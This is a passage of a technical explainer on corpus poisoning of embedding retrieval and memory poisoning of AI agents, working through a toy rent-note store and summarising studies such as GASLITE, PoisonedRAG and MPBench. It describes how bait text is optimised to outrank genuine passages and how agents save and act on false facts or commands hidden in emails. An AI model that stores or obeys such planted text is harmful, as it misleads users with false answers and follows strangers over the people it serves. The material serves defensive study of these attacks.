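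Within the pool, a cross-encoder should help most with texts that have the right name but lack the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues didn't test a cross-encoder, so it is less clear how well one would avoid the preferences they found. ColBERT, which also compares question and text piece by piece, still chose the misleading document in more than nine cases out of ten. Another reason for caution is that Amiraz and colleagues found that the wrong passages left near the top after reranking were more distracting.

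A standard cross-encoder also scores each text separately, so notes A, B and C, which all answer half of the rent question, can still rank above note D. For the question "How much is my rent?", notes A and F each give a complete answer, and the cross-encoder's scores don't show which is out of date. To settle that, the program has to store when each note was written and either replace the old note or give the language model the dates.

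## Why can bait text reach the top k?

A text can also rank too high because it is bait text, which somebody wrote so that its embedding would rank high for chosen queries, whatever its content. Researchers use the term corpus poisoning for inserting bait text into a collection that a retriever searches. It works because the search compares vectors without checking whether a text is true or where it came from.

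### A false note in the rent store

Suppose someone adds note X to the original five notes. X gives the wrong rent amount and due date, and its arrow points at −5 degrees. The question "How much is my rent and when is it due?" points at 0 degrees, so X has a similarity of cos 5° = 0.996 and ranks first. With k = 3, the prompt now contains X, A and B, and note C drops out.

X ranks first because it addresses both halves of the question, whereas note A addresses only one. By the earlier estimate, a true note with both facts would lie at −7.5 degrees and score 0.991, just below X. Changing the digits in a sentence barely changes its embedding, as notes A and F showed, so the true and false versions get nearly the same score. Who wrote the note doesn't affect the score either.

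In general, a new text x enters the top k if

cos(q, x) > s_k(q)

where s_k(q) is the similarity of the text that held rank k before x arrived. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, start from this condition when they define the attacker's aim. In the rent store, the score to beat depends on k as follows.

| k | Note that X pushes out | Score to beat | Widest angle from the query |
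|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (amount) | 0.940 | 20° |
| 2 | B (amount) | 0.927 | 22° |
| 3 | C (amount) | 0.914 | 24° |
| 4 | D (due date) | 0.819 | 35° |
| 5 | E (restaurant) | 0.342 | 70° |

With k = 3, the prompt contains the true amount twice and the false one once, so a model could detect the contradiction. Nothing in the prompt contradicts the false due date, because note D would not make the top three even without X. With k = 4, X pushes out D, so the prompt contains only the false due date. A larger k lets in more true notes, but it also lowers the score that bait needs to reach the prompt.

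Bait text can usually outscore genuine texts, because their writers didn't have one particular question in mind. For a question about the name of a cowboy hero's horse, the best genuine passage in a collection of 8.8 million scored 0.905 with the embedding model E5. The passage that Ben-Tov and Sharif had optimised for the question scored 0.976. An attacker doesn't need to read the stored texts to do this, because moving a passage's embedding closer to the question's always raises its score, and a similarity near 1 beats almost anything a store is likely to contain.

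### One text for many questions

People phrase questions in many ways, so an attacker who prepares for one exact wording will often miss. A single text can serve a whole group of questions if it lies near their average. Take n questions with the vectors q₁ to qₙ. Because the dot product is linear, the average similarity of a text x to all of them is

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · x) = m · x, where m = (1/n) Σ qᵢ

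The vector m is the average of the question vectors. If x has length 1, the product is largest when x points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m. This length is close to 1 when the questions lie close together and shrinks as they spread out.

Of three questions for the rent store, the one about amount and date is at 0 degrees, the one about the landlord's phone number is at 5 degrees, and "When is the rent due?" is at −30 degrees (an invented angle, like the others). Their average points at −8.2 degrees and has a length of 0.964. Note X, at −5 degrees, is about three degrees from that average. It scores 0.996, 0.985 and 0.906 on the three questions, so it ranks first for two of them and second, behind note D, for the third.

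Adding the question about the dentist appointment, at 150 degrees, moves the average to 2.5 degrees and reduces its length to 0.50. A text in that direction still ranks first for two of the rent questions and second for the other, but its similarity to the dentist question is −0.843, and no other direction would raise the average similarity above 0.50. An attacker who wanted to bait both subjects would need a second text. Questions that the store can't answer are the easiest to bait, because their best matches are weak. The best match for the dentist question is the restaurant note, at 0.174, so any text within 80 degrees of the question would rank first.

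The attacker wants a text to pass the score to beat on as many questions as possible. A good average score doesn't guarantee this, since the text could still fall just short on every question. Ben-Tov and Sharif use the average because their attacker can't see the stored texts and so can't know the scores to beat. It worked well in their experiments, where texts more similar to the average question reached the top ten for a larger share of new questions.

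### The first tests on unseen questions

Earlier work had mostly targeted individual queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few passages could reach the top results for questions the attacker had never seen, in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They grouped training questions by similarity, aimed one passage of 50 word pieces at each group, and tested the passages on other questions. One of their collections was Natural Questions, which pairs real search questions with 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia.

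Two years later, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table shows the share of Natural Questions test questions with at least one bait passage in the top 20. Each cell lists the original result first, then the result of the rerun.

| Embedding model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
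| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on these questions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |

Most of the figures agree well with those in the original paper, but those for the fine-tuned Contriever differ greatly. Li and colleagues found that one passage succeeded for 48.4% of the questions, while the original paper reported 0.5%. They suspect a misprint in the original and got no reply when they asked. Their figures for 10 and 50 passages are also higher, which a misprint in one cell wouldn't explain, so a difference in the set-up seems at least as likely. Either way, the original paper understated that model's weakness.

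The repetition also supports the geometric account. The original calculation compared the passage with many questions separately. Li and colleagues instead compared it only with the average of the questions' vectors. Success rates stayed about the same, while the computing time for one passage fell from four hours to 15 minutes.

Contriever is unusually easy to attack. Zhong and colleagues aimed fifty passages at Natural Questions, and at least one of them also reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions about finance in another collection and 97.2% of those from Quora, a question-and-answer site. A handful of passages worked much less well against the other models, but with 500 passages, every model in the study returned bait for at least half of the test questions.

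Most of these passages were nonsense to a reader and carried no message. When Zhong and colleagues made each passage begin with a fixed conspiracy claim, the attack's success rate against Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The claim takes up part of the text and pulls the embedding towards its own subject, so it is harder to move the embedding towards the questions.

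### Being retrieved and changing the answer

An attacker who wants a false answer must get a text into the top k, and that text must then lead the language model to the false answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections and picked a wrong answer for every question. Each inserted text combined the question with a short passage that supported the wrong answer.

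On Natural Questions, five such texts per question led Google's PaLM 2 to give the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 97% of cases, although the store held 2,681,468 genuine passages and the attacker had no access to the embedding model. The result dates from 2024 and used language models from 2023. Newer models may be less likely to repeat the answer in a false passage, but the choice of language model doesn't affect whether the passage is retrieved.

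Tests of each ingredient alone, on a system using Contriever and k = 5, show that the two conditions are separate. "Retrieved" is the share of the five inserted texts that reached the top five, and "wrong" is the share of questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Inserted texts | Natural Questions: retrieved | wrong | HotpotQA: retrieved | wrong | MS MARCO: retrieved | wrong |
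|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% | 100% | 2% |
| The false passage only | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% | 36% | 57% |
| Both together | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 91% |

Copies of the question filled all five places, as expected with a bi-encoder, but had almost no effect on the answers.

The false passages alone met the generation condition, but on two of the collections more than half of them missed the top five. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them reached the top five on their own. Those questions tend to be long and specific, so a passage written to answer one probably repeats many of its words. When it does, a plain false statement on the right topic is enough to work as bait.

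The 97% is also partly due to the experiment's design. With five inserted texts and five places, the bait filled nearly the whole prompt, and the model saw few genuine passages that could contradict it. The equivalent in the rent store would be three false notes with k = 3. Attacks are harder when prompts mix true and false passages, and the row for false passages alone gives some idea of how they would do. On Natural Questions, only 48% of these passages were retrieved on average, yet 69% of the answers were wrong, so the model must often have given the false answer even when the prompt also held genuine passages.

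Zou and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained the attacker's answer anywhere, so even a reply that mentioned the false claim to reject it would count. When they read the answers themselves, the share counted as wrong fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

### GASLITE: three levels of knowledge about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif study how bad the worst case is for the retrieval condition. Their method, GASLITE, uses the embedding model's weights to search for wording that brings a text close to a target vector. Every bait passage starts with a fixed claim that the attacker wants readers or models to see, followed by about 100 word pieces of optimised text. The optimised text often reads as nonsense, which filters can look for.

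The researchers attacked nine embedding models, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on the 8.8 million web passages of MS MARCO, a collection built around real search queries. They counted an attack as successful if at least one bait passage appeared in the top ten. They tested attackers with three levels of knowledge.

At the first level, the attacker knows the exact query and adds one passage. With MiniLM, the claim alone reached the top ten for none of the 50 queries. Adding the query after the claim raised this to 33%, and adding optimised text raised it to 100%. The average similarities to the query were 0.016, 0.618 and 0.974, which correspond to angles of about 89, 52 and 13 degrees. The claims at this level were hateful statements on unrelated subjects, so they started at almost a right angle to the query. An on-topic claim, such as the one in note X, would start much closer. Passages with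 optimised text ranked first for every query with all nine models.

At the second level, the attacker knows only the subject of the queries. The eight subjects included Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and golf, with between 116 and 494 real queries each. Half of the queries were for aiming the bait and the other half for testing it. At the third level, the attacker wants the bait to appear for any query and has a sample of about 25,000 varied queries. The test used about 7,000 others.

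| Embedding model | Similarity measure | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | Any query, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
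| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ten bait passages, about one in every 880,000, were enough to reach the top ten for most queries on a subject in six of the nine models. With MiniLM, they reached the top ten for 37.9% of queries on average, though the rate varied a good deal from one subject to another.

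Some of the test queries resembled the ones the attacker had used, so Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the test for two subjects with only the 30% of queries least similar to the attacker's. Success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on close matches.

General queries were much harder to target. With 100 passages, bait reached the top ten for fewer than 1% of these queries using MiniLM. The queries' embeddings point in so many directions that no small set of texts lies close to most of them.

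A low figure could also mean that the attack was weak. To test this, Ben-Tov and Sharif placed artificial vectors at the average of each group of queries instead of writing text. For single subjects, GASLITE achieved most of what these vectors did. Most of the remaining resistance therefore comes from the spread of the queries rather than the difficulty of finding the right words. The artificial vectors aren't a strict upper limit, since grouping the queries differently might give better results.

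The top ten is also a strict criterion. With ten passages aimed at a subject, every model, including MiniLM, ranked bait in the top 100 for nearly every query. A system that fetches 100 candidates and chooses the final few from them would almost always have bait among the candidates, and the later steps would have to remove it.

### From the ranking to a real application

To test whether the passages would work in a real application, Ben-Tov and Sharif put the ten they had aimed at Harry Potter queries for MiniLM into Open WebUI, a chat application that uses MiniLM by default. The store held the seven Harry Potter novels, and the application passed the top three chunks to the language model, GPT-4o mini. Each passage began with a claim that Harry was a self-absorbed hero who didn't deserve his fame. The researchers then asked 20 new questions about how the books portray him.

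At least one bait passage reached the prompt for 65% of the questions, compared with 5% when the claim was inserted without the optimised text. This happened even though the application split the books into chunks by its own rules, which often joined a bait passage to part of the novel. The rate is higher than the 37.9% for MiniLM in the main test, despite the smaller k. One likely reason is that seven novels contain far fewer competing chunks than 8.8 million web passages, so the score to beat is lower.

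Only 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry, so the model didn't adopt the negative view in nearly half of the cases where bait reached the prompt. With 20 questions, each one counts for five percentage points. The gap between how often bait reached the prompt and how often the answer turned negative still shows the two conditions operating in a complete system. The setting was also less favourable to the attacker than the tests in *PoisonedRAG*, because most of the prompt could still come from the novels.

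In a second trial, Ben-Tov and Sharif wrote an advertisement that called an invented brand the best phone around but also listed absurd faults, such as deleting the owner's most important photos. They added ten copies to the MS MARCO passages, along with 200 texts that promoted real brands. With E5, the plain advertisement never reached the top ten for test questions from people looking for a phone, but ten optimised versions reached it for 76.2% of them. Texts about the iPhone, which had about 115,000 passages in the collection, appeared for 75.0%. The listed faults made no difference because the search measures how close a text is to a question about good phones, not whether the text describes a good phone.

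### Why some models are easier to bait

The nine models differ widely in how well they resist bait text, even though most are similar in size. MiniLM is the smallest and has 384 dimensions per embedding, yet it is the second most resistant, so neither size nor the number of dimensions explains the ranking.

One cause is the similarity measure. As the restaurant note showed earlier, a dot product increases with the length of a vector as well as with how closely its direction matches the question's. On a collection of arguments, Li and colleagues found that bait embeddings for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages, so bait scored about five times as high at the same angle. This also explains why bait for one set of questions worked on finance and Quora. Dragon+ also uses the dot product but resisted the attack, and its average lengths were 70.87 for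 bait and 65.65 for normal passages, a difference of 8%. MiniLM scales every embedding to length 1, which removes this advantage.

The two Contriever models account for much of the difference between the dot-product and cosine models in the table. Without them, the dot-product models ANCE and multi-qa-mpnet fall between the cosine models E5 and GTR-T5. A dot product lets an attacker benefit from longer vectors, but how much depends on how long the model's vectors can get.

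The models also differ in how they spread texts over the available directions. In some, even unrelated texts have a high similarity, a property called anisotropy. The unrelated claims in the first GASLITE test scored 0.685 on average with E5 but only 0.016 with MiniLM. The formula for the average question shows why this could matter:

‖m‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (qᵢ · qⱼ)

The squared length of m is the average similarity over all pairs of questions. If many questions have an average pairwise similarity of 0.7, the best text reaches an average similarity of about 0.84 to those questions. If the average pairwise similarity is 0.1, the best text reaches only about 0.32, and the attacker needs more texts to cover the same questions.

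This argument is incomplete, because genuine passages also score higher in a crowded space, which raises the score that bait text must beat. For the question about the cowboy's horse, even the third-best genuine passage scored 0.889 with E5. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that success rose with anisotropy among the cosine models, but they present the link as a hypothesis and leave the question of causation to later work.

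Training may explain both patterns. The two most resistant models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, come from the family that Sentence Transformers trained contrastively on a billion varied pairs, which should spread the embeddings out. multi-qa-mpnet starts from the same base network as all-mpnet-base-v2, but ten passages succeeded against it about twice as often. The two models differ in training data, pooling and similarity measure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

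Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested three newer embedding models. Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average of the nine, and Stella was slightly more resistant. Text optimised for a single known query reached the top ten every time with all three.

### What does the attacker need to know?

Anyone can download MiniLM's weights and use them to optimise bait text. Many rival embedding models are open too. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open models among the ten best performers on a leaderboard in 2025. An attacker would still have to find out or guess which model a system uses, but the guess is easier if the system uses a popular default.

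Optimised bait mostly fails if the embedding model is unknown or private. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they moved passages between the two versions of Contriever, and no successes between less closely related models. Li and colleagues repeated this with seven models and mostly got success rates of 0.0%. A string of words that lies near a group of questions in one model can lie far from them in another. The passages optimised for Contriever also had no effect on keyword search with BM25.

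A later method weakens this protection somewhat. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) produced bait with word patterns closer to those of ordinary text, although it makes no sense to a reader. They aimed it at SimLM and tested it on four other ranking models. On most collections, it succeeded more often than bait from the older method.

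But the definition of success is loose. The bait only has to outrank the lowest-ranked relevant document, and in one collection each query has about 95 relevant documents. With SimLM itself, the bait met this definition for 98% of that collection's queries but reached the top ten for only 43%. The results on the other models use the same definition, so they are weak evidence of how often bait would reach a top three or top five.

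In the same tests, genuine documents with 30% of their word pieces replaced at random carried over best. They kept most of their original wording, and every model tends to place ordinary wording about a subject near questions on that subject. This also explains why the attack in *PoisonedRAG* worked without access to the weights. With access, the inserted texts filled all five places on Natural Questions instead of 96% of them, but the share of wrong answers stayed at 97%.

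Access to the model's weights therefore helps an attacker most when one text has to be retrieved for many questions or when its message is off topic. An attacker who can predict a question and write a false answer to it doesn't need access to the model. Note X is this kind of bait. Adding the query to an unrelated claim worked in only a third of cases with MiniLM, compared with 96% with Contriever.

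Bait can reach the top k even when attackers don't see what people ask, as is usually the case. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who had no queries and instead aimed at the average vectors of groups of stored passages. With both versions of Contriever, adding bait equal to 0.01% of the collection put bait in the top 20 for over 80% of queries in two collections. One holds 57,638 passages about finance, so 0.01% is about six texts. The other consists of arguments, and its result is less surprising because its queries are also whole arguments and resemble the stored texts. The attack hardly affected DPR and Dragon+.

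All of these attacks require putting text into the store. Attackers can do this through public sources, since anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, and Zou and colleagues cite a cautious estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. To add text to a company's private collection, an attacker would have to be an insider or get the company to accept an outside document. Strangers can't add text to a store of notes that one person types by hand, but their text can get in when an agent saves its own memories from web pages and messages.

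## What changes when the store is an agent's own memory?

An agent with long-term memory fills its own store. It reads emails, web pages and chat messages, saves some of the content as short notes, and retrieves those notes in later sessions. A session is a single conversation or task, and when it ends, the model loses everything in its context window except what the agent has saved.

If an agent reads an email that gives a false rent and due date, it may save note X from the previous section without being asked. Retrieval then ranks X alongside the user's own notes when it selects the top k. The sender needs no access to the store and plays no part in the later session when the user asks about the rent. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

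### How an agent decides what to save

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which agents write to memory:

- The agent follows an instruction to remember something.
- The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, tells the agent to save anything relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies.
- The model condenses the conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the agent saves the summary.
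- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time.

An email can exploit the model's habit of following instructions because the model reads the user's request and the email as one text, and may mistake a sentence in the email for the user's wish. The other three ways don't require an instruction. For example, a notice about the rent looks worth keeping, so a standing policy or a summary may preserve it.

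Dash and colleagues tested all four with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which an agent encounters hostile text during ordinary work, such as reading email or browsing. They ran two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same language model and checked whether the store contained the attacker's message. On average, OpenClaw saved it in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software and instructions around it. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it condenses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters. The gap was widest for false statements written as plain facts, with no instruction to save them. OpenClaw saved 8% of these and HERMES 65%.

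In some products, the model that talks to the user also decides what to save. In others, such as the widely studied memory system Mem0, a separate program with its own language model reads the conversation afterwards and picks out the memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) compared the two designs using 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code. Each document contained a hidden passage meant to make the assistant save a false statement about its user. When GPT-5.4 controlled its own memory, it saved 99.4% of the false statements about the user's preferences and beliefs, and 97.0% of those meant to change what an agent does. With a separate memory program, the figures fell to 80.4% and 61.5%.

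A separate program probably helps because it extracts facts and drops much of the rest. The same kind of condensing reduced the leakage of secret codes in the experiment described earlier. It protects only weakly against a short false fact, because the program is designed to keep short statements of fact.

### Scoring by similarity, recency and importance

Once a note is in the store, the agent needs a way to rank it. Mem0 uses embedding similarity, like the rent store. *Generative Agents* (2023), which used language models to simulate people, combined similarity with two other measures:

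score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the query. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the memory. *Generative Agents* multiplies recency by 0.995 for every hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it halves about every six days. The system then rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The three α values are weights, all set to 1 in the released code, according to the survey *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). The survey also reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

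The formula can help with outdated notes. Suppose the store holds only four notes: the old rent (A), the new rent (F), the due date (D) and the restaurant (E). The user saved F yesterday, the agent last used A and D 30 days ago, and it used E two hours ago. The importance ratings are invented.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled values added up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
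| F (new rent) | 0.995²⁴ = 0.887 | 6 | 0.934 | 0.89 + 0.67 + 0.99 | 2.55 |
| D (due date) | 0.995⁷²⁰ = 0.027 | 8 | 0.819 | 0 + 1 + 0.80 | 1.80 |
| A (old rent) | 0.995⁷²⁰ = 0.027 | 6 | 0.940 | 0 + 0.67 + 1 | 1.67 |
| E (restaurant) | 0.995² = 0.990 | 2 | 0.342 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

With k = 2, similarity alone would put A and F in the prompt, so the model would get two different rents and no date. The combined score selects F and D, which are the current rent and the due date.

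This result is fragile. If the language model had given the restaurant note an 8 for importance, that note would have scored 2.00 and ranked first, ahead of every note about rent. This is because rescaling stretches the gap between ratings of 6 and 8 to a full point, as much as the whole range of similarities can contribute.

The formula also has no term for who wrote a memory. If the agent saves note X from an email an hour before the question, and the language model rates its importance at 8, X gets the highest value on all three measures and the maximum score of 3. Recency raises a false correction's score as much as a true one's. Each retrieval also resets a note's recency, so a false note that the agent keeps using stays recent.

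The agent may then base further notes on the false one. The agents in the 2023 experiment periodically asked themselves broad questions about their recent memories and saved the answers as new memories. A conclusion such as "the user's housing costs have gone up" could therefore stay in the store after someone deletes both the email and note X.

### How memories return to the prompt

In an ordinary document system, a retrieved chunk usually comes with its source, as in Roitman's template, and a reader can look up the original. An agent's memory often has no source attached. When the agent reads the email, the prompt may show that the text came from outside, but the saved note contains only the rent and the date. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current agents for tracking where a memory came from, and say that agents treat retrieved memories as trusted knowledge.

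Some systems give memories more authority than the original text had. HERMES copies its saved memories into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a sentence from a stranger's email can end up among the operator's instructions. The memories are there whatever the user asks, so HERMES skips the ranking step. OpenClaw, by contrast, retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

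After each successful save in MPBench, the researchers started a new session and asked a related question. The attacker's message affected behaviour in 65% of these sessions with HERMES and 17% with OpenClaw. Multiplying the saving and influence rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives overall success rates of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. These figures come from a single language model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also supplied the hostile text themselves, labelled as untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it. Rates in real deployments could be higher or lower.

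The way a system presents its memories also seems to matter. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested simulated email assistants with five memory systems and four language models. Each assistant's store covered five working days, and the researchers sent it false information by email or calendar invitation in 16 scenarios. The assistants saved the false information in about 98% of cases, and it changed their behaviour in about 60%. Behaviour changed least often with ExpeL, which stores records of past tasks, at rates from 28% to 63% depending on the language model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to the models treating such records as examples rather than as authoritative facts. ExpeL's design isn't safer in general, however, because it was also the system most easily misled by direct commands hidden in an email.

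### Multiplying the three rates

For a poisoned memory to do harm, the agent has to save it, retrieve it and act on it. The probability of all three is

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved | saved) × P(acted on | retrieved)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the agent saves note X with probability 0.9, retrieves it for a question about rent with probability 0.8, and uses it in the answer with probability 0.5. The product is 0.36.

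That is the risk for one question, but the note stays in the store. If the user asks five such questions, and the outcomes are independent once the note is saved, the probability of at least one false answer is

0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.8 × 0.5)⁵) = 0.83

With more questions, the probability approaches 0.9, which is the probability that the agent saved the note at all. An ordinary hostile email can mislead the model only while it is in the prompt, but each related question can bring a saved note back into the prompt.

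Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three rates separately. The table shows their results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, measured in later tasks related to the memory. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
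| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The retrieval rate was 94% to 98%. Once a memory was in the prompt, models acted on it 60% to 89% of the time, according to the paper's abstract and results. The introduction mistakenly gives this second range as the retrieval rate.

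The products are rough estimates, because the researchers used different samples for saving and for the later steps. Their own combined rate for all the steps reached at most 66% for any model on related agent tasks, below the 79% that the table gives for GPT-5.4. For conversations about a related subject, the combined rate ranged from 41% to 74%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false memory about an agent's actions, but it acted on 60% of those that the researchers placed in its prompt. Because it resisted mostly at the saving step, it would have much less protection if such a memory reached the store another way, for instance through an earlier model that used the same memory.

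A separate language model read the stored memories and chose the relevant ones, so these retrieval rates don't measure a top-k search. The model retrieved the false memory for only 13% to 18% of unrelated agent tasks, so the attack still depended on the user raising the right subject.

### Competing in a small store

A memory store may contain only a few hundred notes, with two or three about the rent, so a note can usually reach the top k with a lower score than it would need in the large collections of the previous section.

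Everyday requests are also easy to predict, and the attacker in the email experiment targeted ones such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting. All five memory systems used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, while the attacker tuned the wording with a different embedding model. With GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model, the systems still retrieved the false memory in about 94% of cases. This agrees with the earlier finding that plain wording on the right subject carries over between embedding models. Retrieval fell to as low as 57% with other language models, which rewrote the incoming text less accurately when saving it and so weakened its match with the later request.

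Srivastava and He (2025) also used a small store in *MemoryGraft*, where they tested a data-analysis agent that looks up records of past tasks and imitates them. The store contained 110 records, including 10 poisoned ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check on the data. For each of 12 ordinary questions, the agent combined the top three results from a keyword search with the top three from a FAISS search. The poisoned records made up 9% of the store but 48% of the results (23 of 48).

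Using two searches helped the attacker, because a record needed to rank highly in only one of them. But the 48% overstates what an outsider could expect, because Srivastava and He wrote the 12 questions and all 110 records, including those the attacker's records had to outrank. Their numbers cover only retrieval. They report that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but don't say how often.

A fuller store makes an attacker's text harder to retrieve. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of up to 60 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. The researchers inserted a hostile text once, into something the agent read during the first task, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. In one version, they first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations.

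The extra conversations made all five memory systems tested retrieve the hostile text less often. With Letta, the text reached the prompt in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it. The rate fell by over 30 percentage points in both A-MEM and Memora, but they still retrieved the text in 38% and 44% of later tasks, respectively. A long history therefore protects some memory systems more than others, and a new user's nearly empty store has the least protection.

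### When does the model act on a false memory?

Yang and colleagues also ran 93 sequences that each stayed within one subject, with no earlier conversations in memory. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are for attack texts they had not yet adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Saved | Retrieved (later tasks) | Acted on once retrieved | Acted on (later tasks) | Acted on at least once (sequences) |
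|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | linked notes | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | linked facts and episodes | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | several levels of memory | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Graphiti | a graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |

The retrieval column here covers all later tasks, including those in sequences where the agent had saved nothing. It therefore already includes the saving rate, and multiplying by that rate would count it twice. For A-MEM, 0.90 × 0.23 gives the 21% two columns to the right.

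A memory system can save a text without later retrieving it. Graphiti stored the hostile text in nearly every sequence, but its search returns short statements about how people and things are related. In a banking example that the researchers inspected, these statements did not include the attack.

The independence assumption in the rent example does not hold for Letta. Its agent acted on the attack in 15% of later tasks, and 17% of sequences contained at least one such task. Because these figures are so close, the attack must have worked in most later tasks of a few sequences and in none of the others. With A-MEM, the attack affected more sequences but worked less consistently within each one.

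Rewriting the attack for each memory system mainly made the agent more likely to act on the text after retrieving it. With A-MEM, retrieval rose only from 90% to 93%, but the rate at which the agent acted on the retrieved text rose from 23% to 47%. With Letta, that rate rose from 24% to 64%.

The attack can also spread inside the store. An agent that acts on a false memory may save a record of what it did, including the false instruction. With A-MEM, 40% of the tasks that retrieved the attack included a memory the agent had written or altered after the first save. After the rewriting, the figure was 63%. Several matching memories may also make a false rule look well established, just as notes A, B and C appear to confirm one another.

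In an unreviewed student project from 2026, false notes planted in an assistant's memory usually reached the prompt, but the assistant rarely repeated them. A small attacker model learnt through trial and error to plant false financial facts in a FAISS and MiniLM store much like the one in the rent example. It chose from a fixed list of options, including a "retrieval bait", the part of the note meant to match a later question. With k = 5, the false note reached the prompt in 96.5% of 600 trials, compared with 14.4% when the options were chosen at random. The assistant gave the false value in only 53 of the 600 trials (8.8%).

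The project wrote each false note directly into the store, so the saving rate was 1 by design. Given retrieval, the rate of acting was 53 out of 579, or 9.2%, and the product is

1 × 0.965 × 0.092 = 0.089

which matches the 8.8% apart from rounding. Success varied with the fact. The assistant repeated a false rent in 19 of 100 trials but never a false budget goal. It had other evidence to go on, because the store also held true memories and the prompt included a profile of the user. In about half of the trials it also received some transaction records, and the false answers fell from 10.7% without them to 6.8% with them. This is a small test with one invented user and a 7-billion-parameter model, so its 8.8% says little about commercial assistants.

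Still, competing evidence plausibly explains much of the gap between this 9% and the 60% to 89% in Pulipaka and colleagues' sleeper-memory experiment. Many of their false memories concerned a user's preferences or working habits, and a later prompt seldom contains anything that contradicts a preference. The model can follow the false memory and still appear to do what the user asked. MemoryDojo's rates are also lower because they cover a long series of tasks, many of which probably gave the agent little opportunity to carry out the attacker's aim.

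Both situations occur in the rent store at k = 4, where the true amounts contradict note X's false rent but nothing contradicts its false due date.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

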